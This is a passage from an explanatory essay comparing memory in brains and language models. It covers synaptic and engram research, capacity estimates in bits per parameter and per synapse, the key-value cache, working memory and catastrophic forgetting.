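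An older objection was that mice born without PKMζ have apparently normal spatial memory. ZIP, a drug that researchers had used to block PKMζ, also reversed LTP in these mice, so it must have been acting on something else. Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial...*, argue that a closely related enzyme, PKCι/λ, takes over. In mice whose PKMζ gene they had switched off in adulthood, the level of this second enzyme in part of the hippocampus was about four times normal a week after training. In other mice that lacked both enzymes, LTP faded within one to two hours. These mice learned to avoid the shock zone during a session but had forgotten it by the next day.

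This is a good answer to the objection, but these mice never had PKMζ, and the researchers removed PKCι/λ three weeks before training. The experiment can't show whether the mice failed to keep a lasting memory or never formed one. The drug injections address that point better. ζ-stat had no effect on LTP or memory in mice without PKMζ, as expected if it acts only on that enzyme.

Even if PKMζ and KIBRA keep synapses strong, the content of a memory must depend on which synapses they strengthen. *From Synapses to Circuits, the Role of KIBRA and the WWC Family* reports that mice have poor spatial memory whether they lack KIBRA in certain neurons or produce about two and a half times the normal amount. Abraham and colleagues cite an experiment in which inducing LTP in the dentate gyrus after training made animals forget a place they had learned. The likely reason is that strengthening many synapses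 at once reduces the difference in strength between those that learning had strengthened and the rest.

### Synapses between engram cells

If Hebb was right, synapses between two engram cells should change more than synapses between an engram cell and a bystander. Choi and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a fluorescent protein split into two halves, one on the sending cells and one on the receiving cells. The halves glow only where two cells meet, and different colours show whether each cell was active during learning. Synapses between engram cells in CA3 and CA1 were larger and more densely packed than others. Kwon describes this result as support for Hebb's idea in *Learning Enhances Synapses Between “Memory Cells” in Mice*.

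In *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) came to a different conclusion about the same pathway. They labelled the cells that had been active during learning, then reconstructed the connections in three dimensions with an electron microscope. These cells showed no strong preference for connecting with one another. CA3 engram cells did gain connections, whether or not the receiving cells had been active. They gained them through multi-synaptic boutons, which are swellings on the output fibre that each contact several spines. The two groups labelled cells and identified synapses differently, which may explain the disagreement, but it is still unclear how selectively engram cells connect.

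### Memories that only light can recall

A 2015 experiment by Ryan and colleagues showed that a memory can survive without the usual strengthening of synapses. They trained mice to fear a box, tagged the active cells, and soon afterwards injected a drug that stops cells from making proteins. The mice later failed to freeze in the box, and the synapses entering the dentate gyrus had lost the strength they gained from training. Yet the mice froze when light activated the tagged cells. Susumu Tonegawa, who headed the team's laboratory, said in a press release quoted by The Scientist that in this kind of amnesia memories "could simply be lost and inaccessible for recall". Researchers now use the term "silent engram" for a group of cells that responds to light but not to ordinary reminders.

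Tonegawa's group concluded that learning stores a memory by creating a pattern of connections between engram cells, and that the strength of those connections determines how easily a reminder can retrieve it. The information would still be in the synapses, so this view differs less from the synaptic account than it first appears. Abraham and colleagues add that the drug may not have stopped all protein production, and that it may not have affected strengthened synapses elsewhere in the circuit.

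A January 2026 study from Korea's Institute for Basic Science, by the laboratory that did the 2018 work, distinguishes the number of synapses from their size in the path from the lower part of CA1 to the amygdala. The Asia Business Daily's *IBS Identifies Synaptic Strengthening Between Engram Cells as a Key Condition* reports that fear learning increased both the number and size of synapses between engram cells, with little change in synapses between engram cells and others. One round of a protein-blocking drug prevented most of the growth in size but left most of the extra synapses. The mice then froze less in the box, but shining light on the engram cells still brought the fear back. Repeated rounds prevented both changes, and light then had much less effect.

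This fits Ryan's result well and suggests that a silent engram might consist of extra synapses that haven't grown larger. It isn't conclusive, because no group had synapses that increased in size without also increasing in number. The mice that lost both increases had also gone the longest without normal protein production, which could have harmed their cells in other ways.

### Losing half the synapses

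If a memory is a pattern of connections, the connections should last as long as the memory. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates of spine turnover in the neocortex that range from 4 per cent in a month to 40 per cent in eight days, perhaps partly because opening the skull to look at spines disturbs them. In CA1, a region of the hippocampus, the average spine lasts one to two weeks. If spines there disappear at a constant rate and last ten days on average, only about 5 per cent of those present during learning will remain after a month. Stanford News' *Brain connections last as long as the memories they store* offers the explanation that a mouse's hippocampus only needs to hold a memory for about a month before the neocortex takes over.

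That explanation doesn't cover a much faster loss of synapses in mice, reported in *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention* (Lin, Takahashi-Nakazato and colleagues, 2026). Mice don't naturally hibernate, but activating a particular set of neurons puts them into a similar state. The team first taught mice to fear one box but not another, or to find sugar pellets in a maze, then kept them in this state for two days. Firing in the hippocampus fell by about 70 per cent. Live Science's *Memory may not work how we thought* reports that synapses began to disappear within 30 minutes and more than half had gone within 24 hours.

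The mice remembered both tasks as well as mice that had not hibernated. WPI-IIIS's *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026), a statement from one of the institutes involved, reports that recall improved in some cases. The team also recorded place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot, and found that their map of a familiar place had survived. This is evidence about the hippocampus itself, whereas the mice might have used other regions to help them remember the box.

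Large spines were as likely to disappear as small ones, which counts against the common view that large spines last longer and hold long-term memories. Spines in contact with a multi-synaptic bouton survived better than the rest, as did synapses between engram cells when those synapses were close together on the same dendrite. Lin and colleagues suggest that these clusters are the core of the memory and that many of the other synapses are dispensable.

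For comparison, the researchers kept other mice under long anaesthesia and gave them a drug that prevents synapses from strengthening. These mice also lost many synapses, but their clusters broke up and they forgot the training. This suggests that memory depends on which synapses survive, not only on how many. However, the clusters may not explain the difference, because one group had hibernated while the other had received an anaesthetic and a drug that could itself have impaired memory. Lin told GEN, a biotechnology news site, that the team had found a correlation and had "not yet proven a causal link".

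Spare capacity may explain part of the result. In the outer-product memory described earlier, deleting a random half of the weights reduces each item's signal-to-noise ratio by only about 29 per cent. A distributed memory with spare capacity could therefore survive losing half its connections without any specially protected clusters. The main evidence that something more is involved comes from the anaesthetised mice, which are the weaker comparison.

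The researchers also could test the mice only after they had woken up, and many of the lost spines grew back at the same places on the dendrites. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues similarly report that the spines of hippocampal neurons disappear in the cold and return to the same positions when the cells are warmed. Something must mark those positions while the spines are missing. It could be a neighbouring fibre that stays in place, or molecules left in the dendrite, in which case a count of visible synapses would underestimate what the tissue still holds. In other experiments with hibernation-like states, the withdrawal of synapses left animals with a partial memory deficit, though they still did better than untrained ones.

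Kazumasa Tanaka, who led the work, doesn't think it contradicts the role of LTP in forming memories. The work is mainly evidence against the idea that a memory depends on keeping each of its strengthened synapses, or the largest spines.

### Could the record be inside the cell?

Some researchers think that at least part of a memory is stored within the neuron. In the most conservative version of this view, learning alters the ion channels in a cell's membrane, which changes its intrinsic excitability, or how readily it fires in response to a given input. The clearest example comes from the snail *Aplysia*. After repeated shocks to its tail, it withdraws its siphon more strongly when touched, and its sensory neurons remain easier to excite. In mammals, Josselyn's experiments with CREB suggest that raising a cell's excitability before learning makes it more likely to join an engram, but this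 doesn't show that the memory is stored inside the cell.

A more excitable neuron responds more strongly to most of its inputs, so excitability alone can't record which of thousands of inputs mattered. Learning may also raise excitability in some cases and lower it in others. *Learning-induced plasticity decreases cortical engram cell dendritic excitability during memory recall* (Rosier, Stuyt and colleagues, 2025) reports that excitability decreased in the dendrites of engram cells in the cortex.

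A more surprising case comes from Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellum, which help animals time learned movements such as a blink just before a puff of air. Johansson and colleagues trained these cells directly by stimulating one set of incoming fibres as the signal and, after a fixed delay, another set as the event it predicted. The cells learned to fire less in response to the signal, and their responses reflected the delay. From experiments with different delays, they concluded that the memory of the delay's length must be inside the Purkinje cell rather than in the surrounding network of excitatory and inhibitory cells.

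This is probably the best evidence that a single cell can store something as specific as a length of time. But nobody has shown which mechanism inside the cell stores it, and weaker synapses from the signal fibres are thought to cause at least part of the drop in firing. The evidence also comes from one kind of cell and one kind of learning, so it may not explain much about how a person remembers an event such as a birthday party.

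Bédécarrats and colleagues claim that RNA can transfer a memory from one animal to another. They gave sea snails (*Aplysia*) tail shocks on two consecutive days, extracted RNA from their nervous systems, and injected it into untrained snails. A day later these snails withdrew their siphons for longer when touched, while snails injected with RNA from untrained animals did not. A drug that prevents cells from adding methyl groups to DNA blocked the effect. RNA from trained snails also made isolated sensory neurons, but not motor neurons, more excitable.

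Abraham and two colleagues call this the strongest challenge so far to the synaptic account. One of them, Glanzman, led the RNA study. The obvious objection is that the snails had become jumpier in general rather than remembering anything specific, and a chemical signal could cause that without encoding information about the shocks. In isolated cells, the RNA had no statistically significant average effect on synaptic strength. It is also unclear how the injected RNA escaped the enzymes that normally destroy it. Similar claims about flatworms and rats in the 1960s were abandoned after other laboratories couldn't replicate the results.

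The psychologist C. R. Gallistel argues on theoretical grounds that animals remember quantities, such as the length of a delay or the distance to a nest, and that a change in synaptic strength can't plausibly encode a number in a form that later computation can use. He thinks a stable molecule inside the cell could. DNA methylation, the addition of methyl groups to DNA, is the usual candidate because a cell that repairs one strand can copy the methyl marks from the other. Cells can also remove the marks, so a site could in principle act as an on-off switch. The Purkinje experiment fits this argument, and drugs that block methylation have disrupted well-established memories in rats and in *Aplysia*.

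But these drugs may just deprive synapses of proteins they need, and no one has read a remembered number out of a neuron's DNA. The argument from theory is also weaker than it looks, because a trained language model can give the year of a treaty, and everything it learned about that year is in its connection strengths. Brains needn't work the same way, but this shows that adjustable connections can store numbers.

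Another difficulty for all proposals that put the record in the nucleus is that learning strengthens only some of a cell's synapses, while a mark on its DNA affects the whole cell. Abraham and colleagues consider this perhaps the strongest argument against such proposals. The nucleus would have to receive signals identifying the synapses involved, and its own signals would later have to be directed back to them. Neurons exchange packets of RNA that might carry such signals, but nobody has shown that they do. It seems more plausible that changes in the nucleus help to maintain a memory whose content depends mostly on the connections between neurons.

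### What neuroscientists believe

In 2016 Poo and colleagues wrote that there was "a clear consensus" that particular groups of synapses store memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues checked this in 2024 by surveying 312 neuroscientists, and 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memory depends mainly on lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strength rather than on molecular or subcellular details.

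They agreed much less about what this implies. The researchers asked them whether someone with sufficiently advanced methods could read at least one specific memory, such as a route through a maze, from a static snapshot of a whole brain that included the state of individual molecules. In reply, 45.6 per cent thought this was possible in principle and 32.1 per cent did not. When asked what else might be needed, 46.5 per cent chose recordings of changing brain activity.

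The survey's respondents also estimated the chance that a brain preserved under ideal conditions with chemical fixatives and cold would retain enough information to decode some long-term memories. The median estimate was 41 per cent, but the answers had two peaks, one near 10 per cent and the other near 75 per cent. Engram specialists gave a median of 30 per cent and the others 50 per cent, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

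The sample may not represent the field. Only 33 of the invited engram specialists responded, or 12.1 per cent, as did 7.3 per cent of a larger group who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. The invitation didn't mention brain preservation, which reduces the risk that enthusiasts for it were more likely to reply. But the researchers do have an interest in the subject, since one of the three, Kendziorra, works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which supports research into preserving people after death. Respondents also tended to assume that their colleagues shared their views on whether memories could be recovered from a preserved brain.

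## Storage capacity in bits per parameter and bits per synapse

If connections store most of what a brain has learned, their number and precision must limit how much it can remember, as the number of parameters limits a language model. Researchers have tried to express both limits in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and picking one of $V$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 V$ bits. A system's capacity is the most bits it can store and retrieve. Researchers can measure capacity directly in small language models, but in brains they have mostly measured how finely synapses differ in size, which is a different quantity.

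### Filling a model with random text

Ordinary text is a poor test of capacity because a model can predict much of it without having stored it. For example, a model that has learned arithmetic may give the value of $2^{100}$ even if that calculation was not in its training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carried $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits, so a sequence carried 704 bits. Because the tokens were random, a model could predict a sequence better than chance only by storing information about it.

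To count the stored bits, they compared two code lengths. Without the model, a code for the sequence needs 704 bits on average. With the model, a technique called arithmetic coding can give likely tokens shorter codes, and a sequence $x$ then needs about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits, where $p(x)$ is the probability the model gives it. The difference is what the model has memorised:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = 704 - \big(-\log_2 p(x)\big)$$

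For example, if the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the code needs only 64 bits, so the model has stored the other 640 bits.

The researchers trained transformers with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters for a million steps each, on datasets of increasing size. The models memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the number of stored bits rose and then levelled off, and the researchers took the highest number as the model's capacity. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

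Across 16 combinations of depth and width, average capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights. Doubling the bits per weight raised capacity by only 9 per cent, so most of the extra bits stored no data. Individual 16-bit models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter. All these figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that would store the most.

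To measure memorisation of real text, Morris and colleagues compared each model with a larger one trained on much more text, and counted only the information that the larger model didn't supply. By this measure, the smaller models memorised particular passages until the dataset contained about as many bits as they could hold. With more data, they memorised less and became better at predicting unseen text. The researchers suggest that a full model can only reduce its error further by sharing information between examples, which leads it to learn general patterns.

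However, a model can generalise before its capacity is full. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Some generalised to unseen problems immediately, although they had enough capacity to memorise every answer in the training set. This happened when learning the rule took fewer passes through the data than memorising the same amount of random information.

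### Why the estimates differ

Other measurements have given different numbers of bits per parameter. Song and Ye found about 0.8 when their transformers memorised random answers to pairs of numbers. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated about 2, using synthetic facts. In July 2026, Tan, Du and Feng applied the random-token method to adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that engineers train on top of a frozen model (*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*).

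| Measurement | What the model stored | Bits per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit | Random tokens | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit | Random tokens | 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues, all weights | Random tokens | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters | Random tokens | 2.0–3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Synthetic facts | About 2 |
| Song and Ye | Random answers | 0.785 |

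The estimates vary partly because the researchers counted different things. Morris and colleagues counted every token the model predicted, up to 704 bits per sequence. Song and Ye counted only the answer, which carries about 7 bits when the numbers go up to 113. Their figure may be low because their transformers had to tell thousands of similar pairs apart to produce these short answers, but the two studies also used different architectures and training, so it is hard to be sure. A model trained on written facts probably also needs some of its weights for the wording, which would help to explain why Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate is below 3.6 bits per parameter.

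Measured capacity also depends on training time. By Song and Ye's fitted formula, a model needs about 37 passes through a random dataset that takes up a tenth of its capacity, but about 3,100 through one that takes up half. Tan and colleagues trained their small models for up to 256,000 steps. Their capacity figures would have been 14 to 34 per cent lower if they had stopped at 16,000 steps. The figures were still rising slowly when training ended.

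Capacity also depends on where the trained weights are. With about 37,000 trainable parameters in each case, adapters on MLP layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter and adapters on attention layers stored 2.03. This fits the evidence that MLP layers are good places to store associations, although random tokens contain no facts. One likely reason is that an MLP adapter changes the vector at a position directly, while an attention adapter acts through averages over earlier positions.

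Even the frozen weights can affect how much an adapter stores. When Tan and colleagues attached an adapter to a model with random, untrained weights, the adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter. The model's outputs were so small that no token could get a probability above about 2 per cent, whatever the adapter did. When they added one trainable number that multiplied the output, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter. The number of bits a parameter holds therefore depends on the whole network and its training.

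A model's capacity differs from the amount it stores in ordinary use. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters to do three-digit addition. It stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, although at 2 bits per parameter it could have held more than four million bits.

### Guessing the size of a closed model

Companies often keep the size of their models secret. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates it from how many obscure facts a model can state. A model cannot deduce the founding year of a little-known museum by reasoning, so if it reliably gives such facts, it must have stored them, which takes parameters.

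Li, who works at the company Pine AI, wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Their accuracy $A$ rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of parameters $N$:

$$A = \alpha \log_{10} N + \beta$$

Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. Li estimates the size $N$ of a closed model by measuring its accuracy and solving for $N$. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicted accuracy better than the number of parameters used per token, as one would expect if idle experts also store facts.

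The estimates are very rough, with a 90 per cent prediction interval that extends about 3.2-fold in either direction. For GPT-5.5, estimated at 4.7 trillion parameters, the interval runs from 1.5 to 15 trillion. Li had only two models above one trillion parameters to calibrate the line, so the true uncertainty there is wider. The method also underestimates the size of models that refuse to answer. The estimate for Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8, which Li attributes mainly to more frequent refusals.

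Li justifies the method by the number of bits a parameter can store, but the estimates depend on the fitted line. If a museum was founded between 1500 and 2025, its founding year carries about 9 bits. At that rate, all 1,400 answers would contain roughly 13,000 bits, which about 3,500 parameters could store at 3.6 bits each. The test works because a model that can answer many obscure questions has probably stored a vast number of other facts. The estimates assume that closed and open models learned from similar data. A company could raise its model's score by training it longer on reference works, without adding parameters.

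### Measuring the precision of a synapse

Researchers can't measure a brain's storage capacity by filling it with random strings and checking how much it recalls. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) measured how precisely the brain sets the size of a dendritic spine, which closely tracks the strength of its synapse. The less precisely the brain sets this size, the fewer distinct strengths a synapse can store.

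Sometimes one output fibre forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses receive the same spikes and belong to the same receiving cell, so if activity determines their strength, they should end up the same size. Any remaining difference shows how imprecise the process is. Researchers found 17 such pairs in electron-microscope images of the hippocampus of three rats, and the two spine heads in each pair had nearly the same volume. The median coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 0.083. It was 0.39 for pairs of spines that shared a fibre but were on different dendrites, and these pairs matched no better than random ones.

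The largest spine head in the sample had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. To find how many distinguishable sizes fit into this range, Bartol and colleagues used the formula

$$N = \frac{\log 60}{\log(1 + 2 \times 0.083 \times z)}$$

where $z$ sets the spacing. They chose it so that an observer who assigned each spine to the nearest size would be right 69 per cent of the time, which makes $z$ about 1.02. Each size is then about 17 per cent larger than the one before, and 26 sizes fit into the range. Since $\log_2 26$ is about 4.7, they concluded that a synapse can store 4.7 bits.

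Fewer sizes can be distinguished if the observer has to be right more often. At 76 per cent accuracy there are 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits, and at 95 per cent there are only 14 or 15, or about 3.9 bits. But the observer could not recover the full 4.7 bits from 26 sizes, because nearly a third of the assignments are wrong. If all sizes are equally common and mistakes are always to a neighbouring size, these errors remove about 1.2 bits and leave 3.5. At 95 per cent accuracy, errors remove only 0.3 bits, which again leaves about 3.5. The number of sizes is therefore partly a matter of convention, and 3.5 bits is probably a better summary of the same measurements.

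Seventeen pairs are also a small sample. Their similarity is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0002), but the median variation within pairs, 0.083, is less certain. This median also tends to underestimate the underlying variation, by about a third if sizes follow a bell curve. Correcting for this would reduce the 26 sizes to about 18, or 4.2 bits. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of sizes, so even doubling the variation would remove less than one bit.

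In 2024 Samavat, Bartol and colleagues analysed spine volumes from the same region of the hippocampus, this time accounting for how many spines there were of each size. They found 24 distinguishable sizes and 4.1 to 4.6 bits per synapse.

Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, arrived at a lower figure, 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine, from published measurements of several mammals. They calculated the entropy of spine sizes,

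$$H = -\int \rho(x)\,\log_2\big[\rho(x)\,\Delta x\big]\,dx$$

where $\rho(x)$ describes how common each size $x$ is and $\Delta x$ is the smallest meaningful difference in size. They didn't measure $\Delta x$ from pairs of synapses. They derived it from an assumption about random fluctuations in actin, the protein that gives a spine its shape. For spines with an average volume of 0.1 cubic micrometres, $\Delta x$ comes to a third of that volume, which is much coarser than Bartol and colleagues' steps of 17 per cent. Changing the assumed fluctuations by half can change the entropy by as much as 40 per cent.

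Entropy measures how varied spine sizes are, whatever the cause. Karbowski and Urban report that spine volumes and areas are almost as random as they could be, given their average size. If some of this variety comes from chance growth and shrinkage rather than experience, it raises the entropy without storing memories.

### What a network can recall

Theorists instead choose a learning rule, calculate how much information the network can still recall, and divide by the number of synapses. Morris and colleagues trace one well-known limit, 2 bits per connection, to work by Thomas Cover in 1965 and Elizabeth Gardner in 1988. It applies to a unit that adds up its weighted inputs and outputs yes or no. With $N$ adjustable weights, such a unit can learn arbitrary outputs for about $2N$ random patterns, whatever rule sets the weights. A transformer can exceed this limit because it has many layers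 and its outputs aren't restricted to yes or no.

A simpler memory, named after David Willshaw, has synapses that are either off or on. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues, 2014) describes how it works. A synapse switches on the first time both its cells are active in a pair of patterns, and it stays on. During recall, a cell fires if enough of its switched-on synapses receive input. As the network learns more pairs, more synapses switch on, and eventually the wrong cells fire too. At best this memory stores $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, bits per synapse, though a two-state synapse could in principle hold a full bit.

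Even this figure depends on the task. It counts the full content of the recalled patterns and allows about one error in total, as *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* (Barrett and van Rossum, 2008) explains. Barrett and van Rossum gave a single neuron the easier task of telling learned patterns from new ones, so each pattern could contribute at most one bit. By this measure, Willshaw's rule stored 0.11 bits per synapse.

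Willshaw's rule never switches a synapse off, so a network that keeps learning will eventually have all its synapses on and recall nothing. Barrett and van Rossum looked for the best rule that can learn indefinitely, where each synapse changes according to its own input and new patterns gradually overwrite old ones. With two-state synapses, the best rule stored at most 0.115 bits per synapse, and only when about half the inputs were active in each pattern. Every synapse then changed with every new pattern, so the neuron stored only the latest one. When fewer inputs were active, as is probably the case in the brain, the best rule kept patterns for longer but stored several times less information than Willshaw's.

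In a neuron with many synapses, capacity at first rose with the number of possible strengths per synapse and then levelled off. A synapse with 26 distinguishable sizes may therefore store far less than 4.7 times what a synapse with two sizes stores.

Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014), in *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, calculated the capacity of whole networks of two-state synapses. Networks shown each pattern once stored only a fraction of what Willshaw's rule allows, while those shown the patterns many times could come close to that amount, but only if their synapses almost never switched off. These results are for networks with infinitely many cells, and networks of realistic size shown each pattern once reached only 20 to 40 per cent of their theoretical capacity.

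These calculations leave out the brain's ability to grow and remove synapses, which could raise the number of bits per synapse. In one example from Knoblauch and colleagues, only 28 of a network's 49 synapses are on after learning. Removing the other 21 doesn't affect recall and increases the information per remaining synapse by 75 per cent. The position of a synapse can thus store information that can't be found by measuring its size.

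### Gigabytes, terabytes and human memory

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store $2.9 \times 10^{10}$ bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. One model of this size was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, so it could have memorised at most about 0.002 bits per token on average. A common rough estimate for the human brain is $10^{14}$ synapses. At 4.7 bits each, they would store $4.7 \times 10^{14}$ bits, or about 59 terabytes, roughly 16,000 times as much as the model.

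Both calculations extrapolate a long way, from models with at most 20 million parameters and from 17 pairs of synapses in rats. At 1.9 bits per synapse, the brain's total would be 24 terabytes. The number of synapses is also uncertain. At the density Karbowski and Urban use for the cortex, $10^{14}$ synapses would fill 200 cubic centimetres, less than half the volume of a human cortex.

In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated a far smaller capacity for human memory, about $10^9$ bits, or 125 megabytes. He used experiments on how much people retain from reading text and looking at pictures, allowed for forgetting, and extrapolated to a lifetime. Spread over 70 years of waking life, that is less than one bit per second. His estimate is about a thirtieth of the 8-billion-parameter model's capacity and less than a 400,000th of the synaptic total.

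These figures measure different things, so they don't show that people waste nearly all their synapses, or that a model small enough to run on a laptop remembers more than a person. The 59 terabytes are based on the number of states an observer could distinguish with an electron microscope. The equivalent for the language model is its file size, 16 gigabytes with 16-bit weights. The 3.6 gigabytes are the part of this that the model can give back when used, and nobody has made the corresponding measurement in a brain. If synapses stored 0.115 bits each, Barrett and van Rossum's best case for two-state synapses, the brain's total would be 1.4 terabytes instead of 59.

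A distinguishable state helps store a memory only if learning can set it without spoiling other memories and the brain can use it later. In a distributed memory, storing one item interferes with the others. Reading a synapse precisely is also slow, because many synapses release neurotransmitter in response to only some of the spikes that reach them. If a synapse responds to a tenth of its spikes, Bartol and colleagues' formula implies that averaging out the randomness to within 8.3 per cent takes about 1,300 spikes. A brain that has to answer within a second must combine many imprecise synapses, so it can't recover 4.7 bits from each one. Many synapses also have functions that a memory test wouldn't detect, such as controlling breathing or balance.

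Landauer's estimate is more comparable to the figure for language models, because both are based on demonstrated memory. But Morris and colleagues trained their models on random data until they could hold no more, while Landauer estimated how much people retain from ordinary life. His experiments also provide little information about skills such as riding a bicycle. A fair comparison would require people to memorise random strings until they could learn no more, and no one knows how many bits that would take.

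## Short-term storage, lasting storage and forgetting

How long a system keeps information is a separate question from how much it can store. Someone who reads a door code can usually repeat it ten seconds later but may forget it by evening, while they can remember the name of the French capital for life. A language model also keeps some information only during a conversation and some for as long as its file exists.

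### The key-value cache

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and at each step its attention layers need a key and a value vector for every earlier token. These vectors don't change as the text grows, because each position can use information only from itself and the positions before it. The program computes them once and keeps them in a key-value cache. For each new token, it looks up the stored vectors and adds the token's own key and value.

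The memory this takes is

$$\text{bytes} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{heads} \times \text{vector length} \times \text{bytes per number} \times \text{tokens}$$

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with eight key-value heads in each. Its key and value vectors contain 128 numbers, and each number usually takes two bytes. One token therefore needs 131,072 bytes, and a text of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, needs 13.1 gigabytes. The model's weights take up about 16.

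The novel's text is far smaller than the cache. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token carries at most 17 bits, and the whole novel fits into about 0.2 megabytes. The program could rebuild the cache from the text and the weights, so storing it only avoids repeating the calculation.

The cache also avoids the crosstalk of the outer-product memory because attention keeps every key-value pair separate. The store therefore grows with the text, but the first key is as exact after 100,000 tokens as it was at the start. However, storing information exactly doesn't guarantee that a model will retrieve it well. Zhang and colleagues report that models make poorer use of information in the middle of a long text, even when they can access all of it.

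### Holding a few items in mind

Working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds, has a very small capacity in people. In *Functional specialization and interaction in the amygdala-hippocampus circuit during working memory processing*, 14 people with epilepsy saw four, six or eight letters for two seconds. After a three-second wait, they said whether a test letter had been among them. They were right 98 per cent of the time with four letters, 91 per cent with six and 85 per cent with eight. If half the test letters came from the set, and people said no to any letter they had forgotten, 85 per cent means they remembered between five and six of the eight letters.

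The traditional explanation of short-term storage is sustained firing. In 1989 Funahashi, Bruce and Goldman-Rakic trained monkeys to watch a central point while a light flashed somewhere around it, wait a few seconds, and then look at where the light had been. Some cells in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, kept firing throughout the wait, and different cells did so for different places. Cells that excite one another strongly enough can keep firing after the input ends, much as a Hopfield network stays in a stored state. *Simulations of working memory spiking networks driven by short-term plasticity* notes that subjects fail at such tasks when something, such as a distracting stimulus, interrupts the firing. That supports the explanation, although a distraction may disrupt more than the firing.

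In other experiments the cells were surprisingly quiet during the wait, so the information may have been in a brief change to the synapses. A common model gives a synapse an effective strength of $w\,u\,x$, where $w$ is its lasting weight, $x$ is the share of its neurotransmitter that is ready for use, and $u$ is the fraction of this that a spike releases. A burst of spikes lets calcium build up in the sending cell, which raises $u$ to some value $u_0$. It then falls back towards its resting value $U$:

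$$u(t) = U + (u_0 - U)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

Suppose a burst of spikes raises $u$ from 0.15 to 0.5, and $\tau$ is 1.5 seconds. After 1.5 seconds without spikes, $u$ is still 0.28, so once the neurotransmitter has recovered, a new spike has nearly twice its usual effect. The network's response to its next input therefore depends on what came before. After six seconds without spikes, $u$ is back to 0.156 and the memory is almost gone.

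Nobody could measure brief synaptic changes in a living animal during the silent periods, so Nicolas Masse, David Freedman and co-workers studied them in artificial networks in 2019. According to UChicago Medicine's *AI software reveals the inner workings of short-term memory*, they modelled the networks on the brain, gave them synapses that change briefly with use, and trained them on tasks like those given to laboratory animals. When a network only had to hold an item for a short time, the synaptic change could be enough by itself. When it also had to manipulate the item, it developed sustained firing during training, with more firing in tasks that needed more manipulation. A later review, *Reevaluating the Role of Persistent Neural Activity in Short-Term Memory* (Masse, Rosen and Freedman, 2020), also links the mechanism to the demands of the task.

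These networks show what each mechanism can do, but not which one a brain uses. In *Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity* (2022), Kozachkov, Tauber and colleagues trained networks with and without the synaptic mechanism, and both kinds kept their memories through distractions. Recordings from people don't fit either account neatly. In *Brain-wide single-neuron bases of working memory for sounds in humans* (2025), Berger, Billig and colleagues recorded 1,269 neurons while people held the pitch of a tone in mind. Most of the cells that changed their firing during the wait fired less than usual. A drop in firing can carry information just as a rise can, so this isn't evidence for silent storage, but it shows that looking only for cells that keep firing would miss much of what happens.

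### Why a conversation leaves no trace in the weights

Language models are typically static after deployment (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025, *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*). If a user tells a model a new fact, the model can use it for as long as the words stay in its context. Once the program discards the context and the cache, nothing of the fact remains, because the weights have not changed. Chatbots that seem to remember earlier conversations usually save notes as text and insert them into later prompts. A company may also train a later version on its users' conversations, but this is a separate process that produces a new file of weights.

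The result is a little like Henry Molaison's amnesia after his operation. Developers could update a model's weights after every exchange. A major reason they don't is that new training tends to damage what the model has already learned.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting. It arises because gradient descent on new material moves weights that old material also depends on. If $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ are the gradients of the error on the old and new material, one small training step on the new material alone changes the old error by about

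$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

When the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, the dot product is negative and the old error rises. The training program doesn't detect this, because it measures only the new error.

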